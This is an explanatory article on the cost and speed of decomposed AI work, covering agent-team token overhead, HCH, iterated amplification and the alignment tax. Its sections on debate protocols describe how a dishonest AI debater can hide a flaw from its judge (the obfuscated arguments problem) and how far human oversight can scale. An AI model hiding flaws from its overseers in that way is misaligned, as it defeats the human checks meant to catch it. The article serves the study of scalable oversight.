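# How much slower and costlier is decomposed AI work, and can it still win a race?

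## What decomposed work is and how its extra cost is counted

Decomposed cognition splits a large task into many small subtasks. Limited workers, human or AI, each do one subtask and see only part of the whole, and a person, a weaker AI or a program checks each result. AI safety researchers became interested in it because handing the whole task to one very capable AI requires people to trust a system whose reasoning they may be unable to follow. Splitting the task adds work, because workers read the same material twice, wait for one another and send work back, and the checks take computing power and people's time. For most tasks, the main question is whether the extra work fits the budget. The problem is harder when a task is dangerous but also urgent because a rival is close to building something worse, since people who do it in small checked pieces may not finish in time.

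### One program, built two ways

Suppose a company wants a new database engine that never loses a record it has confirmed, and wants good evidence that the engine behaves as specified. It could give the job to a unified agent, meaning one AI system that does the whole task in a single continuous line of reasoning and memory. The agent reads the requirements, chooses a format for storing records, writes the code that recovers them after a crash, and tests everything. If recovery proves slow in the second week because of the storage format, the agent still remembers why it chose that format, so it changes both parts and continues. The company's engineers can read the logs, but the natural time for them to test anything is at the end.

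In a decomposed approach, a lead worker first writes down how the parts of the engine will fit together. One worker then builds the storage layer, a second the recovery code, and a third the part that answers queries. A fourth receives only the requirements and the running program, and tries to break it. A human engineer approves the design and the test plan before anyone proceeds. Slow recovery now takes more work to fix, because the second worker has to report it, the lead has to revise the design, the engineer has to approve the revision, and the other workers have to read it and redo some of their finished work.

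The example is invented, but people who build agent teams (several AI model instances with separate contexts that exchange messages) know the problem well. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, attributes the overhead to copying context to every agent, sending coordination messages, and summarising results at each handoff. In one experiment, agents assigned as planner, implementer, tester and reviewer spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. A token is the unit of text a language model reads or writes, and developers usually measure and pay for compute in tokens. Anthropic therefore advises having the agent that writes a feature also write its tests, and splitting work only where the parts meet at a clean interface. It makes an exception for a tester that sees only the requirements and the finished program, because that job needs little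 of the earlier context.

Anthropic advises keeping work that shares context together. That advice is about efficiency, and a project that splits its work for safety cannot always follow it, because such a project aims to limit how much context each worker holds.

The safety case also depends on the pieces being checkable, meaning that a human, a weaker AI or a program can judge a step's output without redoing the work. A tutorial by Ought, a research non-profit, distinguishes process-based systems, in which people supervise the individual steps of reasoning, from outcome-based systems, in which they supervise only the final result. How much of real work is checkable is disputed. The essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano the belief that checking is generally easy, and disagrees with it. In the discussion below the essay, one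 commenter gives an example similar to the database. A customer who outsources part of an app gets back a large block of code, and specifying that code precisely enough for a tool to verify it may take as much work as writing it. Another commenter replies that people benefit hugely from relying on work they could not have done themselves. The database engine probably has pieces of both sorts. A program can test whether a record survives a crash, but judging whether the design suits the company's needs takes someone who understands those needs. Where checking a piece costs as much as making it, checking alone doubles the cost of that piece.

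### HCH, factored cognition and pivotal acts

The purest form of the idea is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", which Christiano proposed in 2016. A person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers subquestions exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. Each copy of the person can therefore consult further copies. HCH is a definition for use in thought experiments, and nobody could literally run it. The essay on Christiano's views calls it "the infinite bureaucracy".

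Factored cognition, the more practical relative, refers to mechanisms that break learning and reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a person who has 15 minutes to answer a question and may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes and, in the next version, 100 assistants of its own. The copies are assumed to work so fast that their answers arrive at once. This assumption is harmless for finding out which questions such a tree of copies could answer, but it leaves out the delay that matters in a race.

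A pivotal act is an action that decisively prevents any other project's AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) from destroying the world. The usual example is destroying every GPU, the type of chip AI runs on, which is meant to illustrate how much power such an act would take and is not a plan. The definition is deliberately narrow and excludes work that is just one of many useful contributions to safety research.

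A weak pivotal act is a pivotal act that an AI too limited to be dangerous could carry out. Researchers disagree about whether any exist. Decomposition is relevant because it might let individually weak workers produce a strong result together.

### Compute, calendar time and review

Decomposed work takes extra compute, calendar time and human review, and each is measured separately. The compute ratio, κ, is the compute that the decomposed approach uses divided by the compute that a unified agent uses for the same result. The slowdown, σ, is the same ratio for calendar time. Human review is counted in hours that people spend reading, testing and approving the pieces. It is not expressed as a ratio because an unsupervised unified agent uses no review hours, so the ratio would require dividing by zero.

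The three can move independently, as some made-up numbers for the database engine show. Say a unified agent needs 1,000 hours of uninterrupted running, or about 42 days. The decomposed version uses four times the compute, so κ = 4, but many workers run at once. Its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, takes 400 hours, or about 17 days, however many workers there are. One engineer reviews the pieces for 40 hours a week, and the machines sit idle until each review is done. If the reviewing takes 100 hours, it adds two and a half weeks. The project then finishes in about 34 days, so σ is roughly 0.8 and the decomposed version is faster than the unified agent. If the reviewing takes 400 hours, it adds ten weeks, the project takes about 87 days, and σ is a little over 2, though κ is still 4.

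### Compared with what?

All of these figures depend on the comparator, and published figures often use one that doesn't help here. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that its agent teams used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. A 2025 post by the developer Simon Willison, *Anthropic: How we built our multi-agent research system*, quotes both that figure and Anthropic's finding that a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat. A team therefore used about 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. The smaller figure is the relevant one for choosing how to build a database engine, because a chat is not an alternative for that work.

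Even that is only a rough estimate of κ. Both multiples are averages over the questions people happened to ask, and the teams and the single agents probably did not get the same questions. Token counts also only approximate compute, because Anthropic's team used a large model as the lead and smaller models as workers, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. Finally, κ assumes that both approaches reach the same result, so it cannot describe a task that the single agent never completes. When Anthropic asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, the team found them, but the single agent, searching step by step, did not.

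Comparisons of calendar time also depend on the baseline. Willison also quoted Anthropic's statement that running agents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, compared with a team doing those steps one after another. Anthropic's guide instead compares teams with single agents, and says that teams often take longer overall because they do so much more computing. A reader could take the first statement to mean that σ is about 0.1 and the second to mean that it is above 1, but the two do not conflict.

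In a race, κ and σ should be measured against whatever the rival would run. If the rival is willing to let one unsupervised agent do everything, that agent is the baseline, no matter how reckless that is.

### The alignment tax

Alignment researchers call costs of this sort the alignment tax. In the talk *Current work in AI alignment*, Christiano (2020) described it as the cost of insisting on AI systems that share human values. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, includes developer time, extra compute and lost performance as well as money. It also describes the two ends of the range, which people often write as 0% and 100%. At 0%, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so there is no reason to deploy the unsafe one. At 100%, making the system safe removes all of its performance, so it cannot do the task even with more time and money.

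*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which Jan Leike wrote while leading alignment work at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into three kinds. Performance taxes are any performance lost relative to an unaligned baseline. Development taxes are the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. Time-to-deployment taxes are the "wall-clock time taken to produce a sufficiently aligned model from a pretrained model". A pretrained model has learned from a large body of text but has had no further training in how to behave.

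Leike also proposed a way to measure the first of these, using percentages that mean something different from those above. If the aligned model needs T% more compute at run time to match the unaligned model's performance, the tax is T%. For example, always generating two answers and keeping the better one is a 100% tax, which is survivable. In the notation used here, T is 100 × (κ − 1), and it has no upper limit.

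His second example shows how easy it is to forget the baseline. He put the tax for generating four answers on 10% of tasks at 40%. A commenter on *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a LessWrong post summarising the piece, pointed out that the other 90% of tasks still use the same compute as before. Total compute is 4 × 10% + 1 × 90% = 130% of the original, so the tax is 30%.

We can compare the two scales if we make the simplifying assumption that output rises in proportion to compute. The last column below gives the share of output, 1 − 1/κ, that a project loses if it switches to the safer method without buying more compute.

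| Compute ratio κ | Tax on Leike's measure | Output lost on a fixed compute budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.3 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 11 | 1,000% | 91% |
| no finite value | unlimited | 100% |

Whether the tax in a given row is tolerable depends on what the compute is for. In a commercial market, Leike wrote, even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can easily switch to a cheaper competitor. He was much less worried about the tax on AI used for alignment research. Suppose that before any tax this research takes compute worth 1% of the cost of developing the new AI system. A 1,000% tax multiplies that by 11, to only 11% of the development cost. This calculation fails if each generation of AI has a higher tax than the last, because the taxes then compound. If a fixed amount of research would instead settle the problem for good, all that matters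 is whether humanity can fund it in time. In that case, he thought a 10-fold or even 100-fold performance tax could be acceptable.

Leike's third tax is similar to σ, but it is the time developers take to turn a pretrained model into an aligned one, while σ measures how long the decomposed approach takes on a task once the workers exist. A project in a race faces both delays.

### What money can buy in a race

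Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separated performance, cost and date, and described a scenario in which the first AI past some threshold improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. In that scenario, a project loses if its system takes 100 days longer to build, even if the system is twice as capable at half the price. Kokotajlo applied this to a scheme from the same family as HCH, in which developers train AIs to imitate people and then scale them up. He thought it would be relatively expensive to run, but that this would be only a minor problem, because the first project able to build such an AI could probably attract a great deal of investment, for instance through nationalisation, and spend it on the extra cost. He called these judgements "mere hot takes", and they don't account for the limited supply of chips, which rivals are bidding for too. Still,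 a project can address a large κ directly by spending more money.

Delay is separate from extra cost. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) gives reasons to expect a careful project to take longer: it writes extra code, runs extra tests and cannot always take the fastest route. Leike describes alignment training as a series of steps that must happen in order. Developers collect prompts, then demonstrations, then comparisons between answers, and train the model in between. The sequence took about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three. It became faster because the team already had data and code from earlier work. Only teams that had started early could save time this way, and Leike recommended starting early.

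Expert reviewers are nearly as hard to get at short notice. New reviewers have to learn the design before they can judge any piece of it, and the people best placed to teach them are the current reviewers. In the slower version of the database project, which took 87 days, doubling the number of chips would save no time, because the longest chain of steps already runs as fast as it can. A second engineer who already knew the design and could do half the reading would save 35 days.

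## How large a tree of consultations gets, and how to avoid building all of it

Three numbers settle the size of an HCH tree: how many subquestions each person asks (the branching, b), how many levels of assistants sit below the person at the top (the depth, d), and how many minutes each person works (t). There are b people on the first level below the top, b² on the next, and b^d on the lowest. The number of people, N, is therefore

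N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

and between them they work for t × N minutes.

### The cost of the full tree

Suppose each person asks 10 subquestions and works for 10 minutes, and the tree has 6 levels below the top. The tree contains 1,111,111 people, who work for about 185,000 hours. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 93 working years for one question. Nine-tenths of the people are on the lowest level and answer a small question without consulting anybody. A seventh level would make the tree ten times bigger. If everyone had 100 assistants, as in Ought's example, six levels would hold about a trillion people.

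These figures are upper limits, because a person who can answer alone does not have to ask anyone. An easy question should use only a small part of the tree.

The elapsed time depends on how many subquestions must wait for the answers to others. If every person sends out all ten at once, everyone on a level works at the same time, so the seven levels take 10 minutes each, or 70 minutes in total. If each subquestion must wait for the answer to the one before, only one person works at a time, and the tree takes the full 185,000 hours, or 21 years of work around the clock.

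Most real problems fall between these extremes. Someone deciding where to live could send copies of themselves to research the prices, safety and transport of every neighbourhood on their list at once, while someone hunting for a bug has to see the result of one test before choosing the next. If each person asks the ten subquestions in k batches, and reads the answers to one batch before writing the next, the critical path is itself a tree, with k branches at each person instead of ten.

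| Batches per person (k) | People on the critical path | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 70 minutes |
| 2 | 127 | 21 hours |
| 3 | 1,093 | 7.6 days |
| 5 | 19,531 | 136 days |
| 10 | 1,111,111 | 21 years |

The total work is the same in every row. Using two batches instead of one increases the time from about an hour to most of a day, because the extra wait repeats at every level. AI workers might take seconds where a person takes ten minutes, but that would shorten every time in the table by the same factor.

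### Training a model on one level at a time

Christiano proposed iterated amplification and distillation as a way to get a deep tree's answers without running the tree. Developers start with a model that imitates a person working alone for ten minutes. In the amplification step, they give a person ten copies of that model as assistants, which makes a tree with one level below the top. The person and the assistants answer a large set of questions together. In the distillation step, the developers train a new model to give the same answers directly, so one call to it does the work of the person and all ten assistants. In the next round, the person gets ten copies of the new model, so their answers imitate a tree with two levels below the top. After six rounds, one call to the model imitates the whole tree of 1.1 million people.

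Suppose that each round uses 100,000 training questions. Each question takes 11 calls, one for the person's part and ten for the assistants, so six rounds take 6.6 million calls. That is about as many as six full trees take, but the project makes these calls only once. A project with one question to answer would do better to run the tree, while one with a thousand questions would save more than 99% of the calls by training.

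The illustration leaves out the compute for training and a large amount of human work. If real people did the person's part every time, they would need 600,000 ten-minute sessions, or 50 working years. Developers would also have to train a model to imitate the person's part, using a much smaller sample of real sessions. The rounds have to happen in order, since each one needs the model from the round before. At two weeks a round, the first answer would arrive after twelve weeks. In a race, this delay matters less if the project can do the training before it knows exactly which questions it will need to ask.

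Imitation also has a limit that more training questions cannot remove. A single call can match a million people only if the answer can be reached with less work than they did. If the tree tried a million possibilities one after another, and the problem has no shortcut, the model cannot learn to solve it in one call.

### Is redundancy cheap?

Critics of HCH point out that people make mistakes and overlook things. Defenders reply that nearly all the work in the tree could go to rival attempts, criticism and double-checking. They add that even such heavy redundancy only multiplies the human training time by a constant, because distillation stops the extra work from multiplying at every level.

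If each person sent every subquestion to three assistants instead of one, the branching would go from 10 to 30. A tree that people actually ran would then grow 679 times larger, to 754 million people. With distillation, each training question would take 31 calls instead of 11, and the whole programme would take 18.6 million calls, only 2.8 times as many as before. The person at the top would have three times as many answers to read, whatever the depth.

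But each round of distillation adds its own mistakes, and the next round builds on them. Suppose that the starting model is flawless, that each distillation gets one answer in a thousand wrong, and that an answer is also wrong whenever any of the ten answers it relies on is wrong. The error rate is 0.1% after the first round, about 1% after the second, about 10% after the third and 67% after the fourth. Keeping it near 10% after six rounds would require each distillation to get only about one answer in a million wrong. A set of 100,000 questions is too small to measure an error rate that low.

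Redundancy, such as having three assistants vote, is meant to stop this growth. With ten subquestions per person, it works only if fewer than one wrong answer in ten gets past the check. If one in twenty gets past, the error rate in this example never rises above 0.2%. If three in ten get past, it reaches about 29% by the sixth round. Three copies of one distilled model were trained on the same examples, so they will often make the same mistake, whereas three people might well make different ones. The constant-factor claim holds for cost, but redundancy makes the answers reliable only if the copies' mistakes are mostly independent, or if something other than another copy does the checking.

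### Following one path

Debate saves work differently, by following only one path down the tree. One AI, A, gives an answer and supports it with ten subclaims. A second AI, B, picks the subclaim it thinks is false. A has to support that subclaim with ten more, B picks again, and so on until they reach a statement simple enough for a judge to check directly. In the illustrative tree, the path includes 7 of the 1.1 million statements, one on each level, and the judge rules only on the last.

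The original debate proposal, from 2018, assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) studied debates in which the honest debater has ordinary limits. One debater writes out every step of a computation, some of which call for a human judgement. The other names one step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. They proved that, ignoring constant factors, a computation of T steps requires T log T work from the debaters and l log T from the judge, where l is the length of one question put to a human. The number of human judgements does not grow with T, and the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

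This protocol nearly eliminates human review, but it doesn't reduce the compute, because A still writes out the whole argument. For 1.1 million steps, T log T is about 22 million, so the debaters may do more work than the tree itself contains. The result also rests on the strong assumptions that both debaters can accurately predict what a human would say about any step, and that a human could in principle have checked the argument by reading all of it.

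Human judgements vary from person to person, which makes the saving less certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number K to measure how far the final answer can move when the humans' answers shift slightly. The debate then needs on the order of K² human judgements. If K is small, that number stays fixed however long the argument is. In the worst case K is as large as T, and nothing is saved. A project planning its review hours also cannot assume that a fixed number is small. With the constants printed in the protocol, settling one disputed step would take about 20 million samples of human judgement when K = 1, though those constants are there to make the proof work, and a machine-checked version of the proof uses different ones.

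If we count only what the judge reads, the total can be tiny. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that a judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits of a debate about a computation with s elementary logic operations. For 1.1 million operations, that is 24 bits. B uses 21 of them to identify the wrong operation, and the other three are that operation's output and two inputs. This result again assumes all-powerful debaters, so B can always find the faulty operation.

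### When nobody can find the flaw

B may know that A's argument contains an error but be unable to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has appeared in experiments as well as in theory. In a standard example, a fast test shows both debaters that a very large number, the product of two primes, is not prime. A still claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. B knows that at least one of those statements is false, but to identify it B would have to factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. If B picks a range at random, it probably won't contain a factor, and A will win.

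*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that B estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. A then challenges one of the estimates as too high or too low and earns a reward in proportion to B's error. If A has hidden one false subclaim among ten and neither side can tell which it is, B can say 90% for each. Whichever one A chooses, B is probably off by only 10 percentage points. If A hides the flaw the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so A gains almost nothing by hiding it.

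To keep the guarantee, one such debate may take on the order of q × 2^(3q) × n × d³ / η² queries to A's model, where q is the number of subclaims at each step, n the length of the question, d the depth and η the error that the designers will tolerate. With ten subclaims, q × 2^(3q) alone is about 10.7 billion, almost 10,000 times the size of the illustrative tree. Splitting each claim in two reduces this factor to 128, but a tree with a million statements at the bottom then needs 20 levels, and 128 × 20³ is about a million, before counting n or η. The guaranteed method therefore saves no queries on a tree of this size. It can save queries on far larger trees, because each extra level doubles the tree but raises d³ only a little. A trained estimator might also need far fewer queries than the proof allows for.

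The assumptions about computing power are more realistic than assuming it is unlimited, but they are still restrictive. The honest A must be able to answer every subquestion it raises, and B needs somewhat more compute than A. The guarantee against a dishonest A holds on average over many questions. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, where ρ measures the instability. B can defeat a correct but unstable argument, so the protocol rejects some true answers for the sake of safety. The July 2026 version of the paper changed the definition of stability because the earlier one led to an error in the main theorem.

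ρ also determines how much of the saving from following one path remains. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* with a claim that counts as true if most published papers on a subject support it. If A says that 66 of 99 papers do and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be bad, so B can pick one at random and have about a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the lie. Here ρ is 4. If A says that only 50 papers support the claim, one bad paper would overturn it, and B might have to check all 50. Under their rules, B may object that an argument is too sensitive, and A then loses at once.

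When B cannot see the flaw, a debate of depth d has at least a 1 in ρ^d chance of exposing a false answer, so the judges have to run it many times. The numbers below are for the illustrative tree, which has ten subclaims at each step and six levels.

| Sensitivity ρ | Lowest chance that one debate exposes a false answer | Debates for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| 4 | 1 in 4,096 | about 18,900 |
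| 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 4.6 million |

At ρ = 4, a human would check about 18,900 final statements. At ten minutes each, that is 3,150 hours, or a little over a year and a half of one person's work, against 93 years for the full tree. The bottom row describes an argument in which all ten subclaims must be true. In that case, ρ equals the number of subclaims, and it takes less work to check all million statements on the lowest level. Li and colleagues also proved that cleverer rules would not help much, because any protocol that can ask for human judgements but cannot look inside the process that produces them needs on the order of ρ^d judgements.

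Much engineering looks more like the bottom row. The database engine from the earlier example must never lose a confirmed record, and one bad part is enough to break that promise. Overlapping tests can make the argument that the engine is correct less delicate, because a bug would get through only if several tests were misleading at once. But someone has to write and run those tests, so the project still does some of the work of building the tree.

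### Answering each question once

Caching means storing the answer to a question and reusing it whenever the same question comes up. A repeat on the lowest level of the illustrative tree saves one person's ten minutes, but a repeat just below the top saves the work of a branch of 111,111 people. If half of everyone's subquestions were repeats, each person would in effect have 5 assistants instead of 10, and the tree would shrink by a factor of 57, to 19,531 people.

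Few questions repeat unless people learn to phrase them so that they make sense on their own. "How long does this disk take to confirm a write?" may come up all over the database project, but "Is the assumption in the second paragraph safe?" will probably never come up twice. Running every level of the tree in parallel also loses some of the benefit of reuse, because two people often ask the same question before either has an answer to share. Reuse also spreads mistakes, since a wrong stored answer reaches everyone who asks, but a reviewer only has to correct it once.

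Ought saw caching as a way to make experiments with people affordable. Its software would record what a person did in response to a question and repeat it whenever the identical question came up. Ought (2018) planned to put off extensive experiments until it had an app that could do this. It also admitted that it should already have run some simple experiments with several people, to find out cheaply how much harder a task becomes when the people working on it cannot see the whole.

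### Ought's experiments with people

The best-known of Ought's experiments ran from September to November 2018 and had no such automation. It was a relay in which each player worked for ten minutes on a puzzle from the website Project Euler, then passed a shared document and a code editor to somebody who had not seen the earlier work. The puzzles require some mathematics as well as programming. The relay ended when a player found the right answer, which the website could confirm. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a puzzle.

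The 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. Three players in a row solved one easy puzzle by building on each other's code. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because one line of code was wrong and no one could find it in ten minutes. One player later recalled spending whole turns reading ten-page documents. That player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

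The relay used 12 hours of work for each puzzle solved, which is 8 to 36 times what one player would have needed. The figure is rough because most of the hours went into puzzles that nobody finished. Ought did not run a proper comparison with people working alone, and it thought players might improve with practice. The relay was also a chain rather than a tree, so nobody could send out ten subquestions at once. Every player could also see the whole puzzle.

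A later experiment, Ought (2020), came closer to the tree. It tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together judge a claim about a film review. An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported it with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert chose quotations to rebut each step. At least four judges estimated how likely each step was to hold, and a claim passed only if all its steps did.

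With two levels of argument, the judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so they were right on about 69% of the claims. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The 69% overstates the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the rule for combining the judgments after seeing the data, and another reasonable rule gave 59%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and adding the second level made no clear difference. The experiment used about 32 judgments per claim, although most people could read one of these reviews in a few minutes.

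Some errors came from splitting up the text. One claim was that a film was about a group of high-school activists. Quotations from the review that called the activists rich kids and brats seemed to support it. Other remarks in the review made clear that the activists were adults, and that one had finished college, but these remarks were scattered, and the rebuttal had to fit into short quotations. Someone who read the whole review would easily have understood that the activists were adults.

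### The dispute over what the experiments showed

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who also disagrees with Christiano about how easy checking is, thought the relay had failed in the way anyone who knew large companies would expect. A participant had told him that people kept repeating each other's work, and that eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle alone. In Wentworth's view, what is scarce in any organisation is a good way to divide the work so that each piece can be done without knowing about the others. Anyone who could reliably find such divisions, he thought, would already be making a lot of money from them.

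He also argued that some failures would remain however many workers were added. A person who cannot tell a real expert from a convincing fake cannot solve the problem by delegating the choice, because choosing a delegate takes the same knowledge. If he is right, κ has no finite value for such tasks, because no tree, however large, reaches the result.

Defenders of the approach answered that a few dozen people without automation do not test it. One of them had predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played. He expected one hard puzzle to take the relay over 250 hours of work, more than 50 times as long as a single person would need. The defenders are interested in vastly larger trees, with automated workers and stored answers, which can use methods close to brute force that would be absurd for a small team. If each person asks two subquestions, a tree 99 levels deep contains about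 10^30 people, and a model could learn to imitate it in about 99 rounds of distillation.

The reply is fair about the relay, because an experiment that both sides expected to fail cannot settle much between them. But it leaves the defenders without evidence from people that the larger trees would work. Those trees are possible only through distillation, so their quality depends on the error rate of each round, and errors can grow far more over 99 rounds than over six. At one week a round, the training would also take almost two years, which is too long for most projects in a race unless they started early.

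Wentworth was not persuaded by the appeal to size, because in his experience organisations work worse as they grow. But he accepted that AI workers differ from a human bureaucracy in one way. Once copies of a single model have worked out a good way to cooperate, all of them have it, whereas a company has to teach its methods to each new employee. He thought researchers should test this advantage on people straight away by giving them an elaborate protocol and enough time to learn it, neither of which the relay's volunteers had.

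## What splitting the work costs in tokens

Ought could measure its volunteers' work only in hours, but the software that runs AI agents counts every token each agent reads or writes. Since 2025 several groups have used those counts to compare teams with single agents, with widely different results. Some teams used less than half as many tokens as one agent, while others used several times as many and did worse. Most of the difference comes from the kind of task and from how many tokens the researchers let the single agent use.

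### Where the extra tokens go

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so at every step the software around an agent sends it the instructions and everything that has happened so far, and the model reads all of it again. AI developers store text that a model has just read and charge less when the model reads it again. At Anthropic's prices in July 2026, storing a text for five minutes cost 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later reading cost a tenth of that normal price.

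A team loses much of this discount because every new worker starts with an empty context and has to read the shared instructions and background itself. *Claude Code Multi-Agent Orchestration*, a guide from Claude Fast, a company that sells add-ons for Anthropic's coding agent, compares ten new workers with one worker called ten times. The shared text costs 12.5 times its normal price with ten workers, but 2.15 times with one, because that worker stores the text once and then rereads it nine times at the discounted rate.

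Workers researching related questions also can't see which pages the others have opened, so they will read some of the same ones. Whatever one agent tells another is billed twice, as output from the agent that writes it and as input to the agent that reads it. Anthropic charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token, so long reports are expensive.

Merging the results can cost more than the work itself. LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests between AI models, gave 21 tasks to one model and then to a group of three. According to LiteLLM's *Model Fusion*, two of the three cost $21.27 in total. The third, Anthropic's Fable 5, combined the drafts and cost $70.37, more than the $67.13 for the entire single-model run. The three models solved 14 tasks and the single model solved 9, so the cost per solved task still fell by 12%, although 21 tasks are too few to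 rule out luck.

### Counting the tokens in a debate

These costs grow at different rates as a team gets larger. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, worked out the total for one common arrangement, in which K agents all answer the same question and then revise their answers over T rounds after reading each other's. (This kind of debate is a discussion among equals, without the judge and the adversary of the safety proposals.)

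Say that one call uses c tokens of prompt and ℓ tokens of answer. Every agent makes one call in every round, which comes to KT(c + ℓ) tokens. From the second round on, each of the K agents also reads the K − 1 answers that the others wrote in the round before, which adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens. Dividing the total by c + ℓ, the cost of one call, gives the number of independent answers that a single model could have produced with the same tokens:

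k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is ℓ / (c + ℓ), the answer's share of one call's tokens. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the calls contribute 10 and the messages contribute 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 10, so k is 20. The same debate uses as many tokens as 65 single calls with ten agents and 230 with twenty, and messages account for 190 of the 230. If every agent rereads the messages from all earlier rounds, token use also grows with the square of the number of rounds.

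A tree like HCH avoids most of this cost, because only the person who asked a question reads the answer to it. On the same assumptions, a tree of N calls costs about N + (N − 1)r answers. At r = 0.5, that is about 1.5 per call whatever the tree's size, compared with 5.75 for the twenty-agent debate. This is a good reason to use a hierarchy when a project needs many workers, although each lead can then become a bottleneck.

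The formula matters mainly because it sets a fair comparison. With enough tokens for 20 answers, a single model can give all 20 and take a vote, without any agent reading another's work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed 14 pairings of model and benchmark from a study by Choi and colleagues. On average, one answer was right 67.0% of the time, a two-round debate among five agents 71.5%, and a plain vote among five answers 74.7%. The five votes were the debaters' own first-round answers, so the agents would have done better on average to vote without debating. At r = 0.5, the debate also used four times as many tokens as the vote.

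### Why a summary cannot beat the full context

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, published a theoretical reason to expect results like this. Let C be everything in a single agent's context, Y the correct answer, and M the messages that members of a team pass on. The team writes M from C, so M cannot contain any information about Y that was missing from C. In symbols,

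I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory.

A unified agent with the full context can achieve an error rate at least as low as the team's, because it could write the team's messages to itself and apply the best possible method of answering from them. In the database example, the storage worker might report that records go to disk in fixed blocks but leave out that a power cut can leave the last block half-written. The recovery worker cannot deduce the missing fact from the report, however capable it is, whereas the unified agent wrote the storage code and still has it in view.

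The argument depends on the agent making perfect use of its context, and real models overlook things, especially in long or cluttered texts. Once an agent uses only part of C, we can't conclude from the theorem that it will do at least as well as a team, because the team's messages may preserve something the agent would have missed. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that the theorem assumes an ideal reader with unlimited computation. A real model often improves by working longer on the same information, and talking to other agents is one way of working longer. The argument also takes C as given, but a team can collect more information than a single agent. Anthropic's single agent failed to find the board members of the technology companies because it never collected the information.

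Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with a sequence of workers that passed messages along, using a small open model, Qwen3-30B. To find the limit of the single agent's advantage, they damaged the text the model had to work from. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent did better, but at 70% the sequence of workers was clearly ahead. Blanking out tokens gave a similar result. Adding irrelevant sentences on the same topic, which is closer to what agents meet in practice, narrowed the single agent's advantage but did not reverse it.

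### Results at equal budgets

Their main experiment gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. The questions came from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and were "multi-hop", meaning each answer requires linking several facts. The table shows the average accuracy over four models. A planner divided up the question in the "ordered steps" and "parallel subtasks" arrangements, while both agents in the debate worked on the whole question.

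| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Ordered steps | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens the models hardly reason at all, and Tran and Kiela set those results aside. At 1,000 tokens the single agent leads. At 10,000, the three arrangements in which every worker sees the whole question, including debate, have almost caught up, but the two that divide the question have not. This last result matters most for decomposition, which works by dividing the question.

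Single agents often used far fewer thinking tokens than the limit allowed. On the MuSiQue questions, with a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 260 thinking tokens alone and about 530 as a team of workers in sequence. It answered 33.1% correctly alone and 28.7% as a team. In 23 cases that the team got wrong and the single agent got right, the correct answer had appeared in the team's reasoning but dropped out before the end. Thinking tokens exclude prompts and final answers, so the comparison omits some of the tokens used for messages and repeated instructions, and counting those would make the teams look worse. However, the questions involved no tools and fitted easily into one context, conditions that suit a single agent best.

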